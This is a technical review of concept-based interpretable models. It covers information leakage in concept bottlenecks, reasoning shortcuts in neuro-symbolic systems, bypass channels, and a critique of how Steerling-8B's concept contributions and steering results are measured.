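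The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A leak-free model, trained independently, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units beside its 22 concepts identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as the leak-free model did. Such a model barely responded to interventions, in which a person corrects its concepts, unless it was trained with the new loss term. With that term, accuracy rose as a person corrected more concepts, and it ended higher than the leak-free model's accuracy with all 22 corrected.

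Espinosa Zarlenga also compared what the two models relied on and found that, for each species, they shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted units. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45. When the leaky model was trained without the new term, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the leak-free one does.

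An earlier result from Koh and colleagues also suggests that concepts can help even in a model that can leak. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the jointly and independently trained concept models each misidentified 48%. The joint model usually outperforms the independent one but did not here, perhaps because some of the information it leaked was about the background. It still relied on backgrounds less than the ordinary network did.

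### Control and explanation

One worry about leakage is that it makes corrections unreliable, and these experiments answer it fairly well. Koh and colleagues had found that correcting just two concepts lowered the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they set λ to 0.01 for the knee model, correcting concepts slightly increased the error. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that leaky models don't have to fail this way, and that training can make them respond well to corrections even when most concepts are missing.

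Better answers after concept corrections are weaker evidence than they seem that a model uses its concepts as people expect. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". In an intervention, a person corrects a concept by selecting the list that matches the truth. If training includes interventions, the encoder can learn to put more information about the answer into the list it predicts a person would select. Correcting the concept then improves the answer partly because the selected list contains this extra information.

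They call this alignment leakage and found it in two of five data sets, including the bird photographs. It was stronger in models whose training included more interventions. It shouldn't arise in Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 extra units, because an intervention there inserts a fixed number that encodes only the concept's value.

The other worry is that a person who reads the concept scores will misunderstand why the model gave its answer. An intervention can't settle this, because it replaces the original score and whatever information it contained. If a score of 0.8 encoded "white wing, and probably this species", setting it to 1 shows how the model responds to a white wing, but not what the 0.8 encoded.

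In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the new loss term but no loss for predicting concepts. This network also became more accurate when a person set 22 of its units to the true concept values. When nobody set them, those units reflected the concepts only loosely. Given one bird that has a concept and one that lacks it, the concept's unit gave the higher value to the bird with the concept about 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the models trained to predict concepts. People could control this network through its units, but they would often be misled if they read the units' values as descriptions of the bird.

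The comparison of the five largest weights doesn't establish that the explanations are adequate either. With 500 extra units, many small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and a weight's effect also depends on the size of the value it multiplies, as Pruthi and colleagues showed for attention. The accuracy figures are more informative. The leaky model's accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher, so on at least a quarter of the photographs it was right and the concept-only model was wrong. For those photographs, a list of 22 concepts leaves out much of the reason for the leaky model's answer.

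Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete concept set even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. The 22 concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they can fully explain why a leak-free model gave its answer, because the model computed it from them alone. The reply conflates these two explanations. A leak-free model is wrong more often than a leaky one, but its reader is better placed to see why.

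Whether a partial explanation misleads depends largely on where the leaked information is. If it is in a separate residual part and the label predictor is a sum, the explanation can include how much that part contributed, as Madsen and colleagues' coverage condition requires. Readers then know how incomplete the explanation is, although the residual part is a bypass channel and has its own difficulties. If the leaked information is inside the concept scores, its contribution can't be reported separately, because each score combines it with the concept in a single number.

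Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of information hidden this way. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If signs of spread leak into the score for tumour grade, a doctor will think the grade led to the recommendation. Training under intervention could make the model respond sensibly when the doctor corrects the grade, but the doctor still wouldn't know that the original recommendation depended on signs of spread.

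The leaked information could also be a shortcut, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general. That is true, but many people choose a concept model because they expect to see such shortcuts in its concepts, and they won't see one that leaks into a correctly predicted concept.

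## Right answers from concepts with the wrong meaning

Hard concepts, which are either yes or no, can leak little extra information. Writing the rule from concepts to answers by hand also prevents the label predictor from learning to use any information that does leak. But neither step determines what a yes or a no means. If training uses labels only for the answers, the model can get every answer right even when its encoder gets every concept wrong.

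### Swapping zeros and ones

Suppose each input is a pair of pictures, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The correct answer is the exclusive-or of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network reads each picture separately and outputs 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes the exclusive-or of the two outputs. Suppose the network has learned to output 1 for every picture of a 0 and 0 for every picture of a 1.

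| True digits | Correct answer | Network's concepts | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible case, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. This is a failure of identification, meaning the training data aren't enough to distinguish the intended concepts from the swapped ones. It can happen in a model with no spare capacity, since the swapped concepts are as easy to compute as the correct ones, and without anyone intending to mislead.

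A network that reads both pictures together has more freedom. It can read 0, 0 and 1, 1 each as either 0, 0 or 1, 1, and it can read 0, 1 and 1, 0 each as either 0, 1 or 1, 0. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that this gives 2⁴ = 16 mappings that fit every answer, 15 of which are wrong.

Their overview also covers a common benchmark in which a network adds two handwritten digits. Suppose it trains on only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Two more examples rule this out. One is two 5s with the answer 10, so the network must read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. The other is a 5 and a 3 with the answer 8, so it must read a 3 as 3, and therefore a 2 as 2.

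When one network reads both pictures, addition is safe because pairs of identical digits all have different sums (0, 2, 4 and so on), so the sum of such a pair identifies the digit. Exclusive-or is not safe in this way, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. If every pair of identical digits has a different answer, a low error on the answers guarantees a low error on the concepts, but the guarantee is loose. With two pictures, the concept error can be of the order of the square root of the answer error, so a model with 1% wrong answers could have something like 10% wrong concepts.

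### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) developed the current form of the theory of reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, which studies models where a network extracts concepts and a known logical rule turns them into answers. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but uses concepts other than the intended ones.

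Let g be the true concept values of an input, α(g) the values that the network assigns, and β the rule. A mapping α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in them. The number of reasoning shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit, minus one for the intended mapping. The calculation assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that these determine the answer.

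If M combinations of concepts share an answer and all of them occur in training, an unrestricted network can map each one to any of the M and still answer correctly. This multiplies the number of mappings that fit the training data by M^M. For example, suppose a car must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian, and may go only if the light is green and neither is present. The three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) form eight combinations, seven of which mean "stop". So 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings fit, and only one is intended.

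In another case, the network reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. The car stops correctly, but the explanation is false. If engineers reuse these concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

If the count shows that no shortcut of this kind exists, any model that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts, provided that its rule layer never becomes more confident in an answer by dividing probability among concept combinations that lead to different answers. Models that apply the rule with ordinary probabilities meet this requirement.

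Even when many shortcuts are possible, training may not find one, because the intended mapping fits the data too. Marconato and colleagues therefore trained three neuro-symbolic designs on the exclusive-or of three bits, using all eight combinations, until they had 30 models of each with nearly perfect accuracy. All 90 had learned shortcuts. On digit addition with all pairs of digits, between 83% and 100% of the models had. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

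### What each remedy rules out

Researchers have proposed several remedies, and applying the counting rule to the two-bit example gives an idea of how far each one goes:

| Added to ordinary training | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Correct concept labels, but only for the pair 0, 0 | 8 |
| Reconstruction of the pictures from the concepts | 4 |
| A second task: are both digits 1? | 4 |
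| One network that reads each picture separately | 2 |
| Separate reading and reconstruction | 2 |
| Separate reading and the second task | 1 |
| Separate reading and labels for the pair 0, 0 | 1 |

Training a network to reconstruct its input from its concepts penalises it for merging different inputs into the same concepts, but not for swapping concepts, because the decoder can swap them back. Processing each object separately, with what researchers call a disentangled encoder, prevents the network from mixing up information about different objects. This is harder in a street scene, where another tool must first find the objects. Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but an encoder that processes all the objects together could fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Ruling out every shortcut may therefore require labels for every combination.

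The value of a second task depends on the data. In the 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues add products to the two sums above and conclude that only the intended mapping survives. This is a mistake, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both their sum (9) and their product (20) right. In the 2023 experiments, which used three pairs of digits, the combination worked very well. One design scored 99.5 out of 100 for its sums and 0.0 for its concepts when trained on sums alone. With products alone its concept score was 76.1, and with both tasks it was 99.8. (These are F1 scores.)

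Another of the 2023 experiments used only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, all even-even or odd-odd. Although the networks read each digit separately, DeepProbLog, which applies the rule with probabilities, scored 85.1 for answers and 0.1 for concepts. Adding concept labels, reconstruction or a penalty for using too few concept values on its own left the concept score at 0.1. Adding all three raised the concept score to 96.2 and the answer score to 95.4.

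Marconato and colleagues also used real driving scenes with 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for its decisions and 39.4 for its concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the decision score to 68.2. Part of the remaining error came from the human labels, which often wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent.

Where no remedy is practical, a model can at least indicate which concepts the correct answers don't determine. One method trains several encoders and encourages them to find different solutions. In the driving example, their predictions should match for green lights and differ for red lights and pedestrians. A single encoder that predicts each concept independently usually can't represent this uncertainty. For the digits 1, 0 under exclusive-or, it should give the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. But if each digit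 is independently 1 with probability one half, the pair (1, 1) gets a probability of one quarter, even though its exclusive-or is 0 and the correct answer is 1.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do no harm to someone who needs only correct answers on familiar data, and add that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Many of the tests use tasks chosen because they allow shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of such tasks and a way to check a task for shortcuts before training. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found that how a model connects its rules to the learning network is critical to avoiding shortcuts.

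### When the model also learns the rule

Most concept bottleneck models learn both the concepts and the rule that maps them to answers, which gives them more ways to go wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to these models in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They accept a solution that only renames the concepts, such as an encoder that swaps 0 and 1 paired with a rule that swaps them back. They call any other unintended solution that fits the answers perfectly a joint reasoning shortcut.

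In their main example, the model decides whether the sum of two digits is odd. For digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule and about 100,000 if it learns the rule. A version of the earlier guarantee still holds, so a model learns the intended concepts and rule if the task has no joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues compared a model that was given the rule with a concept bottleneck that learned it. Both models processed each digit or object separately, and neither had concept labels. The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 1, and its last column gives the learned rule's score when it receives the true concepts.

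| Task | Rule | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Known | 0.98 | 0.99 | |
| Sum of two digits | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Is the sum odd? | Known | 0.99 | 0.43 | |
| Is the sum odd? | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Scenes with 2 to 4 objects | Known | 0.99 | 0.25 | |
| Scenes with 2 to 4 objects | Learned | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

In theory, the sum task has no shortcuts, and the results agree. In the other two tasks, the models tended to merge different true concepts into a few learned ones. For example, a network can predict whether a sum is odd without distinguishing 3 from 7.

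Concept bottlenecks usually have concept labels, so these results exaggerate the problem for them. In an experiment closer to normal practice, Bortolotti and colleagues removed every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second from the training data, then tested the models on those pairs. A model without labels could learn only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second value from the first. This works for all the training pairs but gives −1 for the missing ones.

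Without concept labels, the model scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the missing ones. Full concept labels raised its score on the missing pairs to only 0.40. The score rose to 0.97 when the rule was also trained directly on true concepts and answers. Correct concepts therefore don't guarantee a correct rule. Reconstruction and the other label-free methods did not improve the concepts or the rule, although contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of the same picture the same concepts and different pictures different ones, reduced merging.

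### Concept labels from other models

Human labels are expensive, so many designers now get labels from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with those from three vision-language models. The three were CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, Grounding DINO, which finds described objects in a picture, and LLaVA, which answers questions about a picture.

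The quality of the labels varied greatly. For birds, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of those present. For celebrity faces, the same figures were 69% and 67% for LLaVA, the best labeller. For computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, they were 32% and 30% for CLIP, which did best on these. Debole and colleagues suggest that these pictures differ too much from the models' training images.

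They also measured leakage in concept bottlenecks trained on these labels. They ranked the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the scores contain extra information. With gap(ℓ) for the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's, the measure is

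LEAK = average of max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (1 − average F1 score with true values).

| Pictures | Source of labels | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Human or exact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | Human or exact | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
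| Birds | Human or exact | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

AUC measures how reliably a concept's score is higher when the concept is present. Guessing normally gives 0.5, so averages as low as 0.25 are hard to interpret, and the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact values. For faces, both models with machine-made labels predicted the person's recorded gender from 39 other features better than the model with human labels did, even though their concepts were much worse.

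On birds, the model trained on human labels leaked the most, but this doesn't show that machine-made labels are better, because LEAK can miss leakage there. If Debole and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' species-wide concept labels, enough true concept values together nearly determine the species, so the model's concept scores can hardly predict it better than those values can. The CLIP-trained model had a LEAK of 0.01 and predicted species almost as well as the human-labelled one, though its concepts were far less accurate. A low LEAK score is therefore compatible with concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

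Better foundation models should reduce these errors. Marconato and colleagues expect training on huge numbers of captioned pictures to separate basic concepts such as colour and shape, since captions often depend on them. But the argument that concept labels rule out shortcuts holds only if the labels are correct. If a labeller regularly marks pedestrians as red lights, its labels train the model to learn that shortcut. Giving concept errors more weight in the loss then makes the model match the faulty labels more closely. The concepts would also pass any accuracy test that uses the same labeller, so designers need a separate set of human-checked labels, including some for pictures with a pedestrian and no red light.

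## Channels that bypass the named concepts

A concept model's answer can depend on information outside the named concepts, even if every label is correct and every concept score contains only its concept. Many concept models include a bypass channel, a path that carries this information to the output. Designers usually add one on purpose, to recover accuracy that the concepts alone can't provide.

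### What a bypass channel adds

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy such a channel recovers. They cut the number of concepts from 112 to 22 for bird photographs and from 85 to 9 for 50 kinds of animal. Then they trained a model with hard concepts, with and without 20 extra unnamed yes-or-no units. The table also gives the AUC of the concept scores, on a scale up to 100.

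| Model | Birds right (%) | Bird concepts (AUC) | Animals right (%) | Animal concepts (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 49.0 | 97.2 | 68.4 | 99.1 |
| Concepts and 20 unnamed units | 64.4 | 97.3 | 91.9 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary network | 64.8 | | 92.5 | |

Adding twenty unnamed units recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The concept scores were equally good with and without them, so a reader who checks only the concepts would see no difference between the two models. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine animal concepts gets only 76.2% of the photographs right, so on at least 15% of the photographs, the model with the extra units must have been right where that classifier was wrong.

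There are several ways to build a channel that bypasses the named concepts. The hybrid models of Mahinpei and colleagues place unnamed units beside the concepts. Another design trains a second predictor on the encoder's full output and adds its prediction to the concept-based one. A third adds new directions to the concept layer and then searches for names for them.

### How training shifts weight to the channel

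Suppose a model computes the score for a species as a·c + b·r. The concept c is 1 if the bird has a white wing and 0 otherwise, and r is an unnamed unit. The score should be 2 for a white wing and 0 otherwise. If r equals 3c, the error is zero whenever a + 3b = 2.

Training starts with both weights at zero. Because r is three times as large as c, the gradient for b is three times that for a, so b grows three times as fast. Training stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The named concept then contributes 0.2 to the score, and the unnamed unit contributes 1.8.

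The model still correctly displays "white wing: yes", but a user who changes it to "no" lowers the score only from 2.0 to 1.8. The concept loss can't prevent this, because it compares c with its label and doesn't depend on a or b. It also doesn't limit r, which can take any scale and encode anything that helps predict the answer.

A larger channel makes the problem worse. When Marcou and colleagues gave their bird model 20 unnamed units, correcting its concepts still raised its accuracy. With 500, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected, as Espinosa Zarlenga had also found with 500 extra units. The corrections improved the concept scores about as much with 20 units as with 500, so in the larger model the correct concepts had almost no influence on the answers.

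Marcou and colleagues then added a loss term, based on Espinosa Zarlenga's, that trains the model to answer correctly from true concept values. This made the 500-unit model respond strongly to corrections and increased the 20-unit model's response. It also raised the 20-unit model's accuracy without corrections from 64.4% to 68.2%. With every concept corrected, that model classified more than 90% of the birds correctly.

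### Corrections that spread to the unnamed units

In the toy example, correcting the concept had little effect because r stayed at 3 after c changed to 0. Marcou and colleagues designed their model so that a correction can change the unnamed units too. For each photograph, the encoder estimates a mean and a variance for every concept score and unnamed unit, and a covariance for every pair, which says how far the two tend to vary together. It treats them all as jointly normal. If a person sets a concept's score to z, the expected value of an unnamed unit becomes

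μ_r + (covariance of r and c / variance of c) × (z − μ_c),

where μ_r and μ_c are the means before the correction. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the unnamed unit's expected value by 1.2. With a covariance of zero, the unit stays where it was.

This addresses the stale copy in the toy example if the encoder has learned the right covariances. Marcou and colleagues warn that it may not have. A concept and an unnamed unit can vary together across photographs even though the encoder outputs almost no covariance between them for any single photograph. Correcting the concept would then barely change the unnamed unit.

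The experiments with 20 and 500 units also show that spreading corrections isn't enough, because both models could do it, but the larger one needed the extra loss term before corrections changed its answers. Even when a correction spreads well, the reader doesn't know what the unnamed units encode. The covariances could also carry hidden information, because the encoder computes them afresh for each photograph and they affect the answer only when somebody corrects a concept.

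### How Steerling-8B divides a score

Steerling-8B applies the same idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model fills in masked tokens (words or pieces of words) in blocks of 64. At each position, it summarises the text in a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would compute the score of each possible token y as the dot product of h with a vector W_y for that token. Madsen and colleagues first divide the hidden state into three parts:

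h = k + u + ε.

The vector k is a sum of 33,732 named concept vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The vector u is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The remainder ε is whatever k and u don't capture. In its final form, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

Because the last step is linear, the score divides in the same way:

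score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y.

If the three terms are 1.0, 3.5 and 0.5, the score is exactly 5.0. But this exact sum doesn't show whether the concepts matter. The remainder, ε, is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts would add up to h even if k were a random vector. Madsen and colleagues confirm that with the remainder included, the last step receives the original hidden state. Raising a concept's activation therefore changes the score only if ε stays fixed. If the software recalculated ε, the change would cancel out.

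Leaving out the remainder would make the division a real restriction. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a version that passes only k + u to the last step. Madsen and colleagues tried it in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short text, accuracy was about 0.31 without the remainder and 0.36 with it. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, even though it had trained without the remainder from the start. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder in Steerling-8B.

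### The four losses

The contents of the three parts depend on four loss terms, which have equal weight in the main training run. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens.

The second is the concept loss. Its labels come from an automatic system called Atlas, which assigns concepts to passages of text, typically about 150 tokens long. The labels don't say which token expresses a concept. The model's probability that a concept appears somewhere in the passage is therefore

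1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the masked tokens. If these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is 0.6. The loss compares this number with the label, so it makes no difference whether "tourism" is active at the word "hotel" or at a comma.

The third term, the reconstruction loss, trains the unnamed concepts to match the part of h left after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts, so they learn to represent everything the named concepts don't cover. The fourth term penalises correlation between k and u. Training also randomly drops part of the remainder, which discourages the model from relying on it.

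To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues initially build k from the true labels instead of the model's own activations. Training on the language-modelling loss then can't improve predictions by adding extra information to those activations. They lower the probability of using true labels from 1 to 0.5 during the first half of the main run, and to zero during a shorter follow-up run, because the model won't have labels when it is in use and must learn to work from its own activations.

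A trial with the smaller model suggests that the true labels help each concept's vector match its name. When their probability fell to zero during the main run, a score from 1 to 5 for this match stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. Performance on language tasks didn't change, so tracking it alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

True labels protect Steerling-8B less than they do in Koh and colleagues' independent training, where the label predictor learns from true concepts alone. Steerling-8B also predicts from the unnamed concepts and the remainder, so true labels keep extra information out of k but not out of the prediction. By the end of the shorter, 150-billion-token run, the model uses only its own activations, and training can again encourage leakage.

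### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues argue that the concepts worsen performance by a small, fixed amount at any scale. They trained models of many sizes with and without concepts and found the lowest loss at each compute budget. This loss falls roughly as a power of the budget. For left-to-right language models, the exponent was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For models that fill in blocks, like Steerling-8B, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them.

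The models with concepts therefore improved faster, but Madsen and colleagues don't take this to mean that concepts help. The concept library has a fixed size, so the concept parts make up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

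The evidence that concepts add a fixed penalty to the loss is weaker than it sounds. Models with and without concepts can be compared only at compute budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², nearly 250 times the largest budget among the small models with concepts. The prediction shows that the loss of a model with concepts can be forecast at that scale, but not how well the same model would have done without them.

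Madsen and colleagues compare the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with six open models of similar size from other developers. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the other models ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the gap of about six points may have little to do with concepts.

The gap was wider after training to follow instructions. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five other models averaged 45.4%. Again, the models differed in training data and compute. A fair measurement would need another 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same data and compute but without concepts.

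### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues track four measures of interpretability. The table shows each measure after the main run, after the shorter run and after training on instructions.

| Measure | Better if | Main run | Shorter run | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between k and u | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
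| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept and name (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution is the most prominent of these. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports a figure of over 84% and argues that it matters for control, because editing concepts then changes what the model does instead of nudging a side channel. The formula is

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

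The numerator of the concept contribution includes the unnamed concepts. With the earlier values of 1.0, 3.5 and 0.5, the concept contribution is 90%, but the named concepts supply only 20%. Unnamed concepts are a bypass channel, since nobody has said what they stand for. The published tables give only the combined figure, so the final 89% could come mostly from either named or unnamed concepts.

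Indirect evidence suggests that the unnamed concepts supply a good part of the concept contribution. When Madsen and colleagues compressed the table of vectors for the unnamed concepts in a trial with the smaller model, leaving the named ones unchanged, concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. The reconstruction loss also trains the unnamed concepts to capture whatever the named ones miss. Moving information from the remainder into the unnamed concepts raises concept contribution without making anything more readable.

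Leaving out the remainder raises concept contribution to 1.0, but Madsen and colleagues point out that this is true by construction and isn't a sign of a better decomposition. The same caution applies to the 0.89 figure. Reporting |k·W_y| over the same denominator would isolate the named concepts' share, and running the benchmark with only k would show how well the model performs with named concepts alone.

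Guide Labs has begun to describe the unnamed concepts and presents a sample of 50 in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. If people can name most of the others accurately, the combined figure will become more meaningful. But these descriptions are written after the units have learned their roles, so they need the same checks as any other post-hoc explanation.

### What the independence penalty misses

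The penalty on dependence between k and u is meant to stop the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. It sums the squared covariances between the entries of k and the entries of u, so it detects only linear relationships. Madsen and colleagues think that is enough because the model adds k and u and the last step is linear. If no entry of k is correlated with any entry of u, their contributions to any token's score are uncorrelated too.

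That is correct for the last step, but the network that computes k and u isn't linear. Suppose "sports" and "politics" each appear in half of all texts, independently of each other, and an unnamed concept is active when exactly one of them appears. The unnamed concept is uncorrelated with either one, but the two together determine it completely. The explanation would show its effect as coming from an unnamed concept, even though that effect depends entirely on two named ones.

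The penalty also adjusts only the unnamed part, u. If the "sports" concept has picked up information about gender, training can lower the penalty by removing that information from u while leaving it in "sports". A low penalty therefore doesn't rule out leakage into the named concepts.

The number also has no natural scale. Doubling the length of both vectors multiplies it by 16, so it's hard to say how much overlap 2.863 represents. Still, it is the worst of the three values in the table, and Madsen and colleagues accept that training on instructions increased the overlap.

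Madsen and colleagues also report that all four measures improve with scale. This held on average across the small models, but the forecasts for dependence were poor. A curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B, and one based on parameter and training-token counts predicted 0.62. The actual value after the shorter run was 1.55. During the main run, dependence stayed low for about two thirds of training and then rose sharply. They attribute this rise to heavier masking and the declining use of true labels, neither of which had caused problems in the smaller trials.

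### Whether the names fit

The concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. In a test on 597,000 passages, Atlas's labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have an average loss of about 0.0022. If Steerling-8B's test passages have similar numbers of labels, a loss rounded to 0.002 isn't evidence that the model detects concepts well.

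The labels come from other models. One language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. Software grouped the tags into clusters, and the same language model named the clusters. A smaller model then learned to label the full training text. A language-model judge rated the smaller model's labels at 2.94 on average, where 3 means a concept is moderately present and 2 means it is weakly present. People gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge in earlier checks.

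Madsen and colleagues also asked people whether the concept names made sense. Nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts, typically with three people per concept. They saw a list of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with the concept, but not the concept's name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from.

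| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that Atlas names groups of words at least as well as people do. But the study tested the library, not Steerling-8B, so the names could fit the labelled passages perfectly while the model's units encode something more or something else.

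The measure in the last row of the earlier table does examine the model. A language-model judge sees the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most and rates how well they match the concept's name. The average of 3.81 out of 5 is encouraging, particularly because no loss in the main run directly trained for it. However, the judge is the same language model that named the concepts in Atlas. The measure also covers only how a concept affects the output, not what activates it. If references to men activate the "sports" concept, it can still raise the scores of words like "football" and "goal" and receive a high rating.

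### Setting a concept by hand

Experiments on Steerling-8B also test whether named concepts control the output. Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers. When they tried this with 72 random concepts after the main run, roughly a third never became active at any strength. They link this failure to less frequent concepts and attribute it to training, in which the model had never encountered added concept vectors.

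In the shorter run, they added four brief phases that trained the model to respond. One loss term rewards the concept for becoming active when its vector is added, and another rewards the model for choosing words typical of that concept. A language-model judge rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main run | 0.03 | 1.11 |
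| Concept described in the prompt, after main run | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after main run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after shorter run | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the texts were worse. The improvement came partly from training the model to respond to interventions. The result shows that users can influence the output through named concepts, but not that those concepts produced the output when nobody intervened.

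### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Barbiero and colleagues are more optimistic about models with a residual. They call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design" and report language models that match equivalent opaque ones. They set two requirements for adding a residual: the interpretable part must be shielded from it (isolation), and the model that includes it must keep the interpretable properties (consistency).

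Steerling-8B partly isolates its named concepts, because the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unnamed concepts and so can't distort the named ones. But the language-modelling loss trains the network that feeds the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. The model also doesn't meet Barbiero and colleagues' basic requirement that fixing the concepts should fix the output, because the unnamed concepts and the remainder can still change the next word when every named concept is held constant.

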